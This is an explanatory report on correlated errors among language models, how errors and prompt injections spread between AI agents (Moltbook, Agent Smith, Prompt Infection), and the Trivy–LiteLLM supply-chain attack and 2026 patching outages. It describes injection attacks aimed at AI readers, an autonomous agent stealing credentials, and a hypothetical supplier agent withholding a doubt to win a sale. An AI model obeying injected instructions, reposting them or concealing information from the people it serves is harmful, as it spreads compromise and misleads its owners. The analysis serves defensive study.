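3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³ = 2.8%

Now suppose that half of each model's errors are common to all three. On 5% of questions they all fail together. On the remaining 95%, each must err independently about 5.26% of the time to bring its total to 10%. The majority is then wrong

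0.05 + 0.95 × (3 × 0.0526² × 0.9474 + 0.0526³) = 5.8%

of the time, about twice as often. Adding more models hardly helps:

| Number of models | Wrong majority, independent errors | Wrong majority, half of errors common |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 3 | 2.8% | 5.8% |
| 5 | 0.9% | 5.1% |
| 11 | 0.03% | 5.0% |

Adding more votes cannot bring the error rate below 5%, because the models share those errors. Unanimous agreement is even more misleading, because the three models in this example are all wrong on one question in twenty, while three independent models would all be wrong on one in a thousand.

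The assumption that half of the errors are shared is realistic. It implies a correlation of 0.47 between any two models' errors, where 0 means no relation and 1 means the models always fail on the same questions. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) measured an average correlation of 0.46 among 15 models on a mix of standard tests.

### How often different models make the same mistake

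Concern about model monoculture draws on Kleinberg and Raghavan's *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (2021). The paper showed that competing firms can make worse hiring decisions overall when they all use the same algorithm, even if that algorithm is the most accurate choice for each firm separately.

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, tested whether using different language models avoids the shared errors of a monoculture. On one public leaderboard, they compared the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen at random among the three wrong options. On a second leaderboard, with 349 models and usually ten options per question, they chose the same wrong answer 42% of the time, compared with 13% for random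 choice.

Models from the same company made more similar mistakes. More accurate models did too, even when they came from different companies and had different designs. As models improve, they make fewer errors, but a larger proportion of those errors may be shared with competitors' models.

Random choice is a low baseline, however, because some wrong options are more tempting than others. People who err on the same question would probably also agree more than a third of the time. These figures also count only the questions that both models got wrong, so they do not measure how often two models fail on the same question. A wrong majority requires models to fail on the same question and give the same wrong answer.

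Kim, Garg and colleagues also simulated a job market with 20 firms. Each firm picked a language model at random to rank applicants, then interviewed the top quarter. About 20% of applicants got no interviews, compared with 0.3% if every firm had ranked them at random. Some of those applicants may have suited none of the jobs, and careful human recruiters would have rejected them too.

Hossain, Yousefi and Lim reported similar results for newer models in *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (September 2026). They asked GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, from three different companies, to judge which of two responses was better. Each model was right on 91% to 93% of 400 pairs, but their errors had an average correlation of 0.56. The models made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would.

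Hossain and colleagues convert this correlation into an equivalent number of independent judges:

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

where n is the number of judges and ρ is the average correlation between their errors. Three judges with a correlation of 0.56 are worth about 1.4 independent ones. However many such judges there are, the total can never exceed 1/0.56, or about 1.8. Ten judges based on five smaller open-weight models had a lower correlation of 0.21 and were worth 3.5. The conversion describes how much independent information the votes contain, and does not predict the accuracy of the majority.

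Mistakes in the answer key could explain part of the high correlation among the best models. When the key is wrong, every model that answers correctly appears to make the same error. If a judge matches the key on 92% of pairs, wrong labels on 3% of the pairs could account for more than a third of its apparent errors. Hossain and colleagues found that adding artificial labelling errors barely changed the correlation among the weaker judges, but those judges made many more errors of their own.

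Chen gave 67 AI models the same 330 mathematics problems, and all 67 failed on 17 of them, or 5.2%. A standard statistical model based on the correlations between pairs of AI models predicted only 2.1%. Pairwise figures can therefore seriously understate the risk that a whole group fails at once, although a wrong answer key or a fault in the automatic grading would also make every model appear to fail a problem.

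Question format also affects how often models all fail. Chen asked models 79 difficult science questions, first as multiple choice and then without the options. All the models failed on 10 of the questions without the options, but on none with them. Agents mostly do open-ended work, so multiple-choice tests may understate how often they all fail. But models that all fail on an open-ended question may give different wrong answers, and a careful reader could notice the disagreement.

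Correlated errors are harder to interpret in forecasts. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions about future events. Much of this correlation may come from the unpredictability of the events. Two good forecasters who both give an event a 70% chance will have the same error if it does not happen, even though neither made a mistake.

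### When a second opinion helps

Whether a majority vote helps depends on how accurate the models are and how much their errors differ. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, while the best single model scored 90.5%. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one model chose the right answer. But the models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average, so the wrong answer often won the vote.

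Chen tested all 455 possible groups of three from a set of 15 models. On average, the majority scored 10 percentage points lower than the group's best member on a hard test and 2 points lower on an easier one, because weaker models could outvote a stronger one. When the models were about equally good, a mixed group scored about 2.7 points higher than the same number of repeated answers from the best model.

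Many copies of one model provide little variety. In *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026), ten agents based on the same model were equivalent to about 1.4 independent forecasters. Together they were right 67.6% of the time, no better than a single agent's 70.2%.

Choosing models from different companies does not reliably prevent shared errors either. In *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026), a model from Google's Gemma family and a large Qwen model made more similar errors than two Qwen models of different sizes. The experiment also replaced a single judge with a two-stage review, which gained 10.0 points when its errors overlapped least with the judge's and 3.0 points when they overlapped most. This result is suggestive at most, because the experiment tested only six versions of the review and two judges. Still, an organisation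 would do better to test whether two models fail on the same examples of its own work than to rely on their brand names.

Discussion among agents can remove the differences of opinion that make a group useful. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer* (2026) describes a case in which agents forecasting an event criticised one another's views until a correct minority opinion disappeared. In another case, agents working in sequence turned weak evidence into a confident probability because the later ones never checked what the earlier ones had found. Collecting each agent's answer before it sees the others' would prevent the first problem but not the second.

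A checker that can read the original evidence may be more useful than another that reads only the same summary. In Wang and colleagues' annotations, an independent judge that read the evidence the agents had ignored could have caught the error in 74% of the failed runs. Checking assumptions against the web page, file or other source could have caught it in 43%. Restoring the agents to an earlier state would have been enough in only 35 of the 95 runs, because the fault was usually in the plan or the task description, which the agents would have followed again. These are Claude's judgements about what would have worked, and nobody has rerun the tasks with these controls.

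### From one owner's team to agents of different companies

In the team experiments, one group of researchers chose every agent's model, wrote the instructions, read every message and could repeat a task with and without an error. But a company whose agent deals with another company's agent usually sees only its own side of the exchange.

The findings on shared mistakes are the most likely to apply between companies, because they concern the models themselves. Two companies' agents can accept the same false statement even if they run on rival models in separate data centres. Their mistakes may be less correlated in practice, since the experiments gave every model the same question, while companies give their agents different instructions, documents and tools.

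Yu and colleagues found that a shared false input does more damage than a local one, and this probably also applies outside the laboratory. If many companies' agents consult the same price list or software manual, one wrong entry reaches them all. The size of the effect is less likely to carry over, because even within one laboratory it depended on the model, the task and how the agents were arranged.

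It is much less clear that central checking would work across several companies. The coordinators in Kim, Gu and colleagues' experiments could assign work to the other agents and inspect the results, but nobody normally has that authority over agents with different owners. Gradient Institute, an Australian research organisation, limited its first guide, *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2025), to agents under a single owner. Even for those agents, the guide warned that "a collection of safe agents does not guarantee a safe collection of agents". The institute's 2026 framework, *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems*, adds that conflicting incentives create new failures when several organisations are involved. For example, a supplier's agent might not mention a doubt about a delivery date because doing so could lose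 the sale.

Repair also becomes harder when agents belong to different companies. Yu and colleagues disabled part of a team of agents, which cut its accuracy to about 17%, and then used their model to choose one agent to restore. This brought accuracy back to 31%, close to the intact team's 32%. But to build the model, they had to compare each agent's inputs with its outputs, and a customer can see what a supplier's agent sent but not what it had read.

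The laboratory tasks also had few lasting consequences. In 92 of the 95 failed runs that Wang and colleagues studied, the agents took no action that involved a shared or outside system. If an agent has already ordered the wrong part or paid the wrong supplier, correcting its assumption does not undo the transaction.

Between companies, contracts, human approval and ordinary software checks can stop errors that would spread freely in an experiment, but attackers can also deliberately write messages that spread. Errors could therefore spread more or less between companies than they do in the laboratory. A more realistic test would give each agent to a separate organisation with private instructions and logs, plant an error in one agent, and measure how many handoffs the error survives and how long the organisations take to trace it. Companies would have to agree to test their systems together,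 and none of the experiments described here ran such a test.

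## Attacks that spread through messages and shared components: Moltbook and LiteLLM

An accidental error spreads only if agents happen to repeat it, but an attacker can write a message instructing agents to pass it on, or can tamper with software that many companies install. There was a prominent case of each in early 2026. On Moltbook, a social platform for AI agents, researchers counted hundreds of hostile messages but did not show that any spread. The spread of the attack on LiteLLM, a software library, is well documented. It relied on stolen passwords and keys, and the attackers did not have to deceive any AI model.

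### Moltbook's first 72 hours

Moltbook opened in late January 2026 as a Reddit-style discussion site where AI agents post, comment and vote. People register the agents and set their instructions. Many of the agents ran on OpenClaw, an open-source program that connects a language model to its owner's files and online accounts.

According to Fortune (2026), the security researcher Simon Willison considered prompt injection Moltbook's most obvious risk. Prompt injection is text that an AI system is given as data but follows as an instruction. A language model receives its owner's instructions and the posts it reads as one stream of text, and it has no fully reliable way to tell them apart. Agents that read Moltbook could also post there, so an agent that obeyed an injected instruction could in principle pass it on to others.

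*Risk Assessment Report Moltbook Platform & Moltbot Ecosystem* (Riegler and Gautam, 2026) analysed 19,802 posts and 2,812 comments from 28 to 31 January and found 506 posts (2.6%) with embedded instructions aimed at AI readers. One account wrote 60 of these posts, which were nearly all identical and asked agents to upvote the post and follow an account. Another account wrote 17 of the 28 comments that contained ready-made commands.

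Riegler and Gautam, who work at the Simula laboratories in Oslo, rated the overall risk as critical and described the manipulation as effective. In Simula's *New security risks emerge when AI agents interact at scale*, Gautam adds that agents "do what they are told". But the 506 posts are attempts, and the study did not measure whether any agent that read one followed its instructions. Vote totals don't show this either. One post had more than 315,000 upvotes, but the researchers acknowledge that vote manipulation could explain such scores.

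To show that an instruction spread between agents, a researcher would have to find agents that began posting it only after reading it. The Moltbook sample was poorly suited to this because it covered about 45% of the site's posts but only 1.2% of its comments. SecurityWeek also reports that, according to the security firm Permiso, some agents posted injections because their owners had told them to, so an agent that posts a hostile instruction may not have got it from another agent.

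SecurityWeek also reports that Wiz, a cloud security company, found only 17,000 people behind Moltbook's 1.5 million registered agents, or about 88 agents per person. Riegler and Gautam had suggested that the many silent accounts were a dormant network that injections could activate, but some of those accounts may have had no running agent.

Wiz also found an exposed key that let anyone who had it read and change Moltbook's entire database, which held access tokens for all 1.5 million accounts. An attacker with the key could have posted directly as any agent on the site, without having to manipulate any model. Moltbook's developer fixed the fault quickly after Wiz reported it.

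A longer study, *No Agent's Land*, covered 228,684 posts from more than 39,500 accounts over 17 days and classed 18.28% as toxic, manipulative or malicious. That category is much broader than prompt injection, so the figure does not mean that injections had become seven times as common. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Lessons from Moltbook* cites the 506 attempts and warns that a single injection can spread through a whole ecosystem of agents. That spread depends on how many other agents each compromised agent reaches, which a count of attempts does not measure.

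### When an injected instruction keeps spreading

Epidemiologists describe the growth of an outbreak with the reproduction number, R. For prompt injection, R is the average number of other agents that each compromised agent infects with the injected instruction. The outbreak grows only if R exceeds 1.

Suppose an attacker compromises 100 agents, each of which passes the instruction on in the next round. The number of newly compromised agents in round n is 100 × Rⁿ:

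| Round | New cases, R = 1.5 | New cases, R = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 |
| 1 | 150 | 80 |
| 2 | 225 | 64 |
| 5 | 759 | 33 |
| 10 | 5,767 | 11 |
| 20 | 332,526 | 1 |

With R at 0.8, the outbreak dies out after compromising 100/(1 − 0.8) = 500 agents in total. With R at 1.5, it grows until it starts to run out of new agents. If agents meet at random and nobody can be compromised twice, the share z that the outbreak eventually reaches satisfies

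z = 1 − e^(−1.5z)

which gives 58%. This is the earlier equation for a single random network, with an average of 1.5 links per node and no nodes removed.

In the same model, an instruction that starts with only one agent dies out by chance 42% of the time, even though R is 1.5. One failed attack is therefore weak evidence that a population of agents is safe.

R can be broken into parts that a platform or an agent's owner might change. If 20 agents read each compromised agent's posts, 15% of those readers obey the instruction, and half of those that obey also repost it, then

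R = 20 × 0.15 × 0.5 = 1.5

Reducing the share of readers that obey to 8% lowers R to 0.8, so a defence can stop an outbreak without stopping every injection. But if the number of readers then doubles to 40, R rises to 1.6. So the requests for upvotes on Moltbook may have mattered more than they seem to, if upvotes put a post in front of more agents.

Protecting some agents also helps the unprotected ones. If more than a third of the agents ignore the instruction completely, an R of 1.5 falls below 1 and the outbreak dies out among the rest too. Owners may therefore spend too little on protection, just as providers may spend too little on backup systems. Owners also cannot work out R from their own agents' logs. According to *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems*, failures can be expected to appear at the scale of the whole population in open environments, where agents meet on public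 infrastructure with no central authority.

### Simulated outbreaks and newer models

Researchers had produced such outbreaks in simulations two years before Moltbook. *Agent Smith* (Gu, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) simulated up to a million agents that chatted in random pairs and could exchange images. The researchers placed one specially altered image in a single agent's memory. The image made agents behave harmfully and pass it on, and it reached almost all of them without further action by the attacker.

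Their model has the same threshold as the reproduction number. In each round, half of the agents ask questions and half answer, and a compromised agent can pass on the image only when asking. Let β be the chance that it succeeds when it asks, and γ the chance that a compromised agent recovers in a given round. A compromised agent then reaches β/2 others per round for an average of 1/γ rounds, so early in the outbreak

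R = β/(2γ)

The outbreak dies out if β is at most 2γ. Gu and colleagues could make β very high because they designed the image to exploit LLaVA-1.5, the model that all the agents ran on. Their simulation was an extreme model monoculture. Agents on a public platform use different models, and an image that works on one might fail on another.

In *Prompt Infection*, Lee and Tiwari (2024) used text instead of images to attack teams of agents based on OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o. Their instructions copied themselves from agent to agent, even when the agents did not share all their messages. Labelling messages from other agents reduced the spread considerably, but only when combined with other safeguards.

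Later tests suggest that newer models remained vulnerable, at least when run in a permissive agent. The Decoder reports that a developer named Valbuena tested the agent OpenClaw with three models and gave it a security score out of 100 with each. OpenClaw scored 2 with Google's Gemini 3 Pro, 4 with OpenAI's Codex 5.1 Max and 39 with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5. With Gemini 3 Pro, 91% of the injection attacks succeeded. All three companies have released newer models since.

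Valbuena's tests measured how well one agent resisted attack, but not how many agents would read a hostile message on a live platform or how many would repost it, so they inform only one of the three numbers in the product above. The 2024 simulations did follow instructions from agent to agent, but they used older models and agents that the researchers had set up to talk to one another. The simulations and the attempts on Moltbook make a self-spreading injection plausible, but none of these studies observed one spreading in the wild.

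An attacker can also reach many agents by supplying something their owners install. Fortune reports that within days, OpenSourceMalware, a group that tracks malicious software, found 14 fake add-ons for OpenClaw on a public download site. They posed as cryptocurrency trading tools but infected users' computers, and one appeared on the site's front page.

### From Trivy to LiteLLM

LiteLLM lets a program send requests to many companies' AI models through a single interface. Developers usually install it from PyPI, the public index of Python packages, about 15 to 20 million times a week. Many of them never chose LiteLLM, because frameworks for building agents install it automatically.

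The attack on LiteLLM began with Trivy, an open-source program from Aqua Security that scans software for known weaknesses. Many companies run it every time they build a new version of their products. According to SOCRadar's *LiteLLM Supply Chain Attack* (2026), an autonomous agent called hackerbot-claw stole an access token from the Trivy project in late February. Aqua replaced its credentials, but not all at once, so an intruder may have been able to see the new ones. Aqua Security (2026) later acknowledged "incomplete early containment", and Microsoft (2026) also traced the next stage of the attack to an earlier incident that had not been fully resolved.

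On 19 March a criminal group known as TeamPCP used the surviving access to publish malicious versions of Trivy. These versions looked like ordinary releases but copied passwords and keys from the machines that ran them, including LiteLLM's build system.

*Security Townhall Updates*, by LiteLLM's chief executive and chief technology officer (Dholakia and Jaff, 2026), describes three weaknesses in that build system. First, the system fetched the security scanner Trivy without specifying a version, so it accepted the malicious one. Second, the scanner ran in the same environment as the rest of the build. Third, that environment contained long-lived credentials for publishing new versions of LiteLLM, which the scanner could therefore read.

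At 10:39 UTC on 24 March the attackers published a malicious version of LiteLLM on PyPI, and a second one 13 minutes later. Both collected keys for cloud services, databases and other systems, and sent them to the attackers. The second version ran even if no program on the machine was using LiteLLM.

Published accounts disagree about how the attackers uploaded these versions. The Hacker News (2026) reports that CloudSEK, a threat intelligence company, said the compromised build had published them, while LiteLLM found signs of a direct upload that bypassed the build. CloudSEK told the outlet that these were two stages of one attack. PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) supports the link to Trivy, saying that the malicious releases followed the exposure of an access token through it. The attackers most likely stole a publishing token during a build and then used it to upload the packages themselves.

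The accounts also disagree about how long the packages were available. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) says about 40 minutes, while PyPI says 2 hours and 32 minutes, with the first user report after 1 hour and 19 minutes. PyPI counted more than 119,000 downloads of the malicious versions. Over 40 minutes, that would be nearly 3,000 a minute, but PyPI puts the usual rate for all versions of LiteLLM at about 1,700. Over 152 minutes, it is about 780 a minute, just under half the usual rate, which fits PyPI's estimate that 40% to 50% of installations automatically fetch the newest version. PyPI's figure is therefore more credible. LWN cites a count of 47,000 downloads in 46 minutes, which may cover only part of the period.

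Download counts don't measure the number of victims, because one company's automated systems can install the same package many times a day. Users of LiteLLM's official container image (a ready-made copy of the software and everything it needs) were unaffected because it specifies exact versions of its components.

### Mercor and the European Commission

Mercor, which hires human experts to produce training data for AI developers, told Fortune (2026) that it was "one of thousands of companies" affected through LiteLLM. The magazine reported that Mercor's customers include Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta, and mentioned unconfirmed reports that the intruders had obtained some customers' datasets and project details.

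Mercor (2026) reported on 25 June that intruders had obtained sensitive information about a very limited subset of its nearly five million experts, that the impact on customer information was very limited, and that employee data was unaffected. Mercor's *Notice of Data Breach* (2026) to affected experts adds that the intruder had access from 24 to 30 March. PyPI blocked the malicious packages within hours on the first day, but blocking a package doesn't cancel the keys it has already copied.

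The notice calls LiteLLM a "code scanning tool", which is probably a mistake. That description fits Trivy much better, so Mercor could have been compromised directly through Trivy, as many other companies were. But Mercor's longer statement correctly describes malicious versions of LiteLLM that stole credentials, and the intrusion began on the day those versions appeared. The spread from Trivy to LiteLLM to Mercor is therefore well supported, although the evidence for the last step comes mainly from Mercor itself.

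The European Commission was a direct victim of the Trivy attack. CERT-EU (2026), the cybersecurity service of the EU institutions, reports that the Commission received a malicious version of Trivy through its normal software updates. On 19 March the attackers obtained a key to one of its Amazon Web Services accounts. They copied about 92 gigabytes of compressed data from a web hosting service that the Commission runs for itself and other EU bodies. The data may include files from at least 29 of those other bodies, which could be affected even if they had never used Trivy.

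In August CloudSEK published a searchable list of more than 2,500 potentially exposed organisations, based on about 434,000 files that the attackers had captured. Trivy is a more likely source than LiteLLM for most of this exposure, although some news reports, such as SecurityWeek's *Over 2,500 Organizations Impacted by LiteLLM Supply Chain Attack*, attributed all of it to LiteLLM. SOCRadar examined 2,188 of the organisations and found that 2,085 (95%) appeared in the records before 24 March, when the malicious LiteLLM versions came out. However, the files came from systems that build software, so they may not cover laptops and servers that installed LiteLLM for other purposes.

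Attacks of this kind also have a reproduction number, which counts compromised software projects instead of agents. If stolen credentials include the right to publish other packages, each compromised project can lead to several more. CloudSEK's *TeamPCP Campaign Timeline* identifies such credentials as the clearest route by which the attack spread beyond Trivy. Attackers used access gained through Trivy to compromise LiteLLM, Telnyx (a package for telephone and messaging services), and products of the security company Checkmarx. One compromised project therefore led to at least three more, but people chose many of the steps, and such a small count cannot predict how far a later attack would spread.

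### The Drift tokens of August 2025

A theft the previous summer had crossed company boundaries in a similar way. Salesloft's Drift is an AI chat agent that talks to visitors on business websites. Businesses gave Drift access tokens to connect it to their accounts at Salesforce, a service for managing customer records. Google's Threat Intelligence Group reported in August 2025 that attackers had stolen these tokens and used them between 8 and 18 August to copy data from many companies' Salesforce accounts. More than 700 organisations were potentially affected.

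As with LiteLLM, AI was involved only because many companies had connected an AI product to valuable systems. The attackers used the tokens directly, so they did not need to trick the chat agent. They then searched the copied records for more passwords and keys. Cloudflare, for example, found 104 of its access tokens in the stolen data and replaced them.

All the Drift tokens gave access through one known application, so Salesloft and Salesforce could cancel them centrally on 20 August. The keys stolen through Trivy and LiteLLM came from many services. No single company could cancel them all, or even list them, so each victim had to find and replace its own.

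### What each victim could see

Some organisations noticed early signs of the Trivy and LiteLLM attacks, but these looked like local problems:

| Organisation | First sign | Likely first interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| Aqua Security | A stolen token in late February | An incident that replacing credentials would end |
| European Commission | Unusual account activity and network traffic on 24 March | One compromised cloud account |
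| FutureSearch, an AI company | A frozen laptop on 24 March | A fault in one machine |
| Other LiteLLM users | Overloaded servers on 24 March | A software bug |

Trend Micro describes production systems where runaway processes used all the available computing power. According to SOCRadar, a bug in the malicious code caused them. Without the bug, the code could have gone unnoticed for much longer. At the European Commission, five days passed between the theft of the key and the first alerts.

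FutureSearch's *Catching the LiteLLM PyPI Attack* (2026) describes how an engineer without training in security research investigated the frozen laptop with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Within the same session, the engineer identified the malicious package and published a warning. FutureSearch says in *litellm 1.82.8 Supply Chain Attack on PyPI (March 2026)* (2026) that it was the first to report the package to PyPI, which received 13 reports in all.

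The attackers also made it harder for victims to share information. Hundreds of automated comments flooded the public discussion of the problem on LiteLLM's project page, and someone using the project owner's account closed the discussion. LWN reports that people were at one point directed to a discussion on another website.

Some of the information LiteLLM needed was public before the attack reached it. On 23 March, the day before the malicious LiteLLM packages appeared, Docker's *Trivy supply chain compromise* (2026) warned that anyone who had downloaded certain versions of Trivy might have had their credentials stolen. To act on that warning, a company had to know that its build system used Trivy, which version it had fetched and which keys the scanner could read.

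The connection between the two attacks became public within about 11 hours of the first malicious upload. At 21:53 UTC on 24 March, Coopersmith (2026), in *litellm pypi packages compromised, infostealer added*, told a security mailing list that the attackers appeared to have used Trivy to compromise other packages. Datadog Security Labs' *LiteLLM and Telnyx compromised on PyPI* (2026), first published the same day and updated later, traced a campaign from Trivy through several other packages to LiteLLM and Telnyx. These outsiders could see more of the route than most victims because they compared reports from different projects, though they could not see who had lost what.

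Google's security firm Mandiant may have had an unusually broad view, since both LiteLLM and Mercor hired it to investigate. But investigators normally work under confidentiality agreements, and neither company's public account describes the other's case in any detail. The first broad public list of exposed organisations came from the attackers' files, nearly five months later. An organisation's presence on that list doesn't establish that anyone used its keys.

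StepSecurity, which sells protection for build systems, says most organisations on CloudSEK's list did not know they were exposed until the list appeared. CloudSEK would not tell The Hacker News whether it had contacted them beforehand. The FBI had warned in July that criminals would probably use the stolen credentials long after the original attack. According to TechRadar, the security researcher Kevin Beaumont found in August that some of the keys still worked, although the organisation they belonged to insisted it had replaced them.

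## The patching wave of autumn 2026: many organisations changing their systems at once

The attackers who compromised LiteLLM exploited systems that automatically fetched the newest version of a program. Leaving software unchanged is also risky, because attackers can exploit any known flaw that its owner hasn't repaired. In autumn 2026 organisations had far more patches, the updates that repair such flaws, to install than a year earlier, largely because AI had made flaws easier to find.

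Between 12 and 17 November 2026, seven large organisations had serious outages, beginning with Microsoft. Several US officials and security experts blamed rushed patches. The public evidence supports that explanation well for one of the seven, the National Security Agency, and contradicts it for at least one other.

### More flaws and less time to fix them

The security research firm VulnCheck counted more than 100,000 newly published software flaws in 2026 by mid-November, over twice the total for 2025. VulnCheck's Josh Bressers attributes most of the increase to AI, according to Observer's *Why Major Technology Systems Keep Experiencing Outages, and What Leaders Should Do* (2026). The number of flaws that Microsoft fixed in its monthly updates rose even faster:

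| Month | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| October | about 170 | about 1,400 |
| November | 63 | 1,235 |

*Banks and the NSA blame US outages on rushed fixes* (Stanciuc, 2026) gives the October figures, and the Observer gives the November ones. The number for October and November combined rose about elevenfold. News reports often quoted the nearly twentyfold increase in November, but November 2025 was an unusually light month.

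Of the 100,000 flaws published in 2026, Bressers knew of only 1,363 that someone had exploited, or about 1.4%, according to The Business Times' *Surge in software patches likely behind recent tech outages, experts say* (2026). But an organisation can't be sure in advance which flaws attackers will exploit, and releasing a patch puts everyone who hasn't installed it in more danger, because the patch helps attackers find the flaw it repairs. Los Angeles Times' *‘It’s not fine’* reports that Google warned in November that attackers were using AI systems to scan software updates, work out what each one fixed and build an attack without human help.

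Installing more patches also makes it more likely that one of them breaks something. Suppose each fix has a one-in-a-thousand chance of causing a serious failure, independently of the others. An organisation that installs 63 fixes in a month has a 6% chance of at least one such failure. With 1,235 fixes, the chance is 71%. These figures overstate the real risk, since no organisation uses every Microsoft product and many of the fixes are released and tested together. Still, to keep the risk at 6% with 1,235 fixes, each fix would have to be about twenty times less likely to cause a serious failure, even though staff have less time to test each one.

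Some organisations hired more people. Bank of America assigned 3,000 of its own staff and hired 1,000 contractors to patch flaws that Anthropic's Mythos model had exposed, according to *'A failure of implementation'* (Forlini, 2026).

### The emergency fixes to PHP

The most urgent repair of the autumn was to PHP, a programming language that runs an estimated 70% of websites. On 21 October its developers released emergency fixes for two critical flaws that security researchers had found with the help of OpenAI and Google models, according to The Next Web's *PHP rushes out emergency patches...* (October 2026). Attackers could use the flaws to break into websites and read memory that might contain passwords, as Business Standard's *What is NSANet, the classified US intelligence network hit by an outage?* explains.

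Word of the flaws leaked early, and many site owners feared being attacked before they could install the fixes. The BBC, the Wikimedia Foundation (which runs Wikipedia) and others temporarily limited access to their sites, according to TechTarget's *PHP2Shell postmortem* (December 2026). Two US senators wrote in a letter that government websites in Europe and elsewhere also went offline after the flaws became public, according to Freedom Bunker's *AI Is Outrunning America’s Cyber Defenses* (2026).

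Operators who limit access to a site accept a small, planned loss of service to gain time for testing. By 26 October attackers had broken into a researcher's deliberately vulnerable decoy servers, but SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* found no reports of widespread break-ins. Nobody can say how much the precautions contributed to this.

### The outages of 13 to 17 November

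On the afternoon of 13 November, the second day of the Microsoft 365 outage, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which runs US air traffic control, halted departures nationwide. Its communications network had become unreliable, so radar and radio signals came and went at 17 of the 22 regional centres that direct high-altitude flights. About 3,500 aircraft already in the air landed safely, according to Travel Noire's *FAA Reveals How A Technology Failure In Arkansas Grounded Flights Nationwide* (2026). Departures resumed at 8:15 p.m. in New York, nearly five hours after the trouble began. Airlines cancelled about 12,462 flights that day, though not all because of the halt, according to MeriTalk's *FAA Investigates Cause of Nationwide Ground Stop*.

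The FAA's head, Bryan Bedford, gave Congress a fuller account on 1 December, according to FedScoop's *Improper configuration, installation led to FAA nationwide ground stop, administrator says*. On 21 October, a technician from L3Harris, the contractor that maintains the network, tried and failed to install a router in El Dorado, Arkansas. The technician tried again on 13 November, unaware that a fault in the site's main fibre-optic line was preventing the router from configuring itself. Bedford said the technician eventually forced the installation through, which sent a flood of signals over a backup copper line and across the network.

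Older equipment became unstable when it received about 1,000 connection attempts every four to five seconds. The work in El Dorado also appeared to trigger problems at a site in Amarillo, Texas, where the contractor had replaced equipment about three weeks earlier. L3Harris ended the cascading failure by disconnecting both sites from the rest of the network.

L3Harris instead blamed an incompatibility between two types of router, made worse by a recent switch from copper to fibre, in a statement quoted by Texas Public Radio's *FAA head details causes behind November national ground stop* (2026). It had completed similar upgrades at thousands of FAA sites without disrupting air traffic, according to the Los Angeles Times' *FAA leader faces Congress* (2026). Both accounts could be true, because a forced installation could expose an existing incompatibility, but they imply different repairs.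 L3Harris said it had asked the manufacturer to change the routers' software, while Hewlett Packard Enterprise, which owns the Juniper router brand, said it had received no such request. On 2 December Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy called for an independent investigation of the contractor and an audit of the FAA's oversight.

On Monday 16 November, JPMorgan Chase, the largest US bank, had trouble processing transactions. In a statement quoted in The Business Times' *JPMorgan Chase bank reports ‘software bug’ is disrupting transactions*, the bank blamed "a software bug in on-premise hardware systems", meaning machines on its own sites. Outlook India's *JPMorgan Chase Outage* reports that an FBI official traced the trouble to software the bank had released earlier that day. Transactions were posting normally by evening.

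The evidence points to a failure at JPMorgan that delayed payments at other banks that Monday. JPMorgan said other banks were affected only in transactions with it, and US Bank said its own systems had not been directly affected. Some news reports described several banking outages because customers of Bank of America, Wells Fargo and US Bank also reported problems.

United Airlines delayed departures for about an hour on the same day because its systems could not give pilots the final weight of their aircraft, which they need for calculations before take-off. The Straits Times' *United Airlines says technology outage that delayed departures has been resolved* reports 645 delayed flights, a fifth of United's schedule for the day, and 25 cancellations. United said there was no sign of a cyberattack but did not give a cause. It had also grounded flights in August 2025 after trouble with a system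 that supplies data for weight calculations.

Apple's outage on 17 November followed what the company called an internal update. Customers had trouble signing in to iCloud, its online storage service, for about four and a half hours, according to International Business Times UK's *Apple Blames Internal Update After Outage Hits iCloud and Apple Pay*. The Straits Times' *Apple works to fix systems* reports that many employees also lost access to systems that used Apple's internal sign-in, and that the internal website for tracking outages went down. Apple did not identify the system it had updated or explain why the update failed. The hotel company Marriott had sign-in problems on its website and app the same day and gave only a "technical issue" as the cause, according to Los Angeles Times' *Tech outages are piling up. Could AI make them the new normal?*.

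Also on 17 November, the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications for the US government, had trouble with NSANet, its classified internal network. *Classified communications network at the National Security Agency goes down* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) quotes the agency as blaming "temporary degradation during scheduled routine maintenance". Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, said in television interviews that the agency had been patching systems after the PHP flaws and that some had not come back up as expected.

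### How well rushed patching explains the outages

Senator Mark Warner, the senior Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee, became the most prominent supporter of the patching explanation. He had spoken with cyber experts at JPMorgan, Apple and the NSA, according to WVTF's *Sen. Mark Warner doesn't believe rogue AI or a foreign actors are…* (2026). But he called his assessment preliminary, and his statement contained no technical findings, according to IANS's *US Senator says recent outages show no sign of cyberattack so far*. He attributed the FAA's failure instead to physical work on its fibre-optic lines, according to WTVR's *Warner on recent tech outages*.

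A spokesperson for Warner's team also told Forlini that botched patches were linked to the outages at the NSA and the banks. Stanciuc relays a Washington Sun report in which three unnamed people said that Wall Street executives and the NSA had privately told members of Congress much the same. These accounts may all come from the same briefings, so they are weaker evidence than independent reports would be. The executives should know what failed at their own banks, but they also have a reason to prefer this explanation, because a rushed security repair sounds more responsible than a careless software release.

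| Organisation | Stated cause | Was a rushed security patch responsible? |
|---|---|---|
| NSA | Scheduled maintenance | Probably: Clayton named the PHP patches |
| JPMorgan Chase | Software bug | Possibly: the bank released software that day, and secondhand reports call it a patch |
| Apple | Internal update | Unknown: Apple has not said what the update was for |
| United Airlines | None | Unknown |
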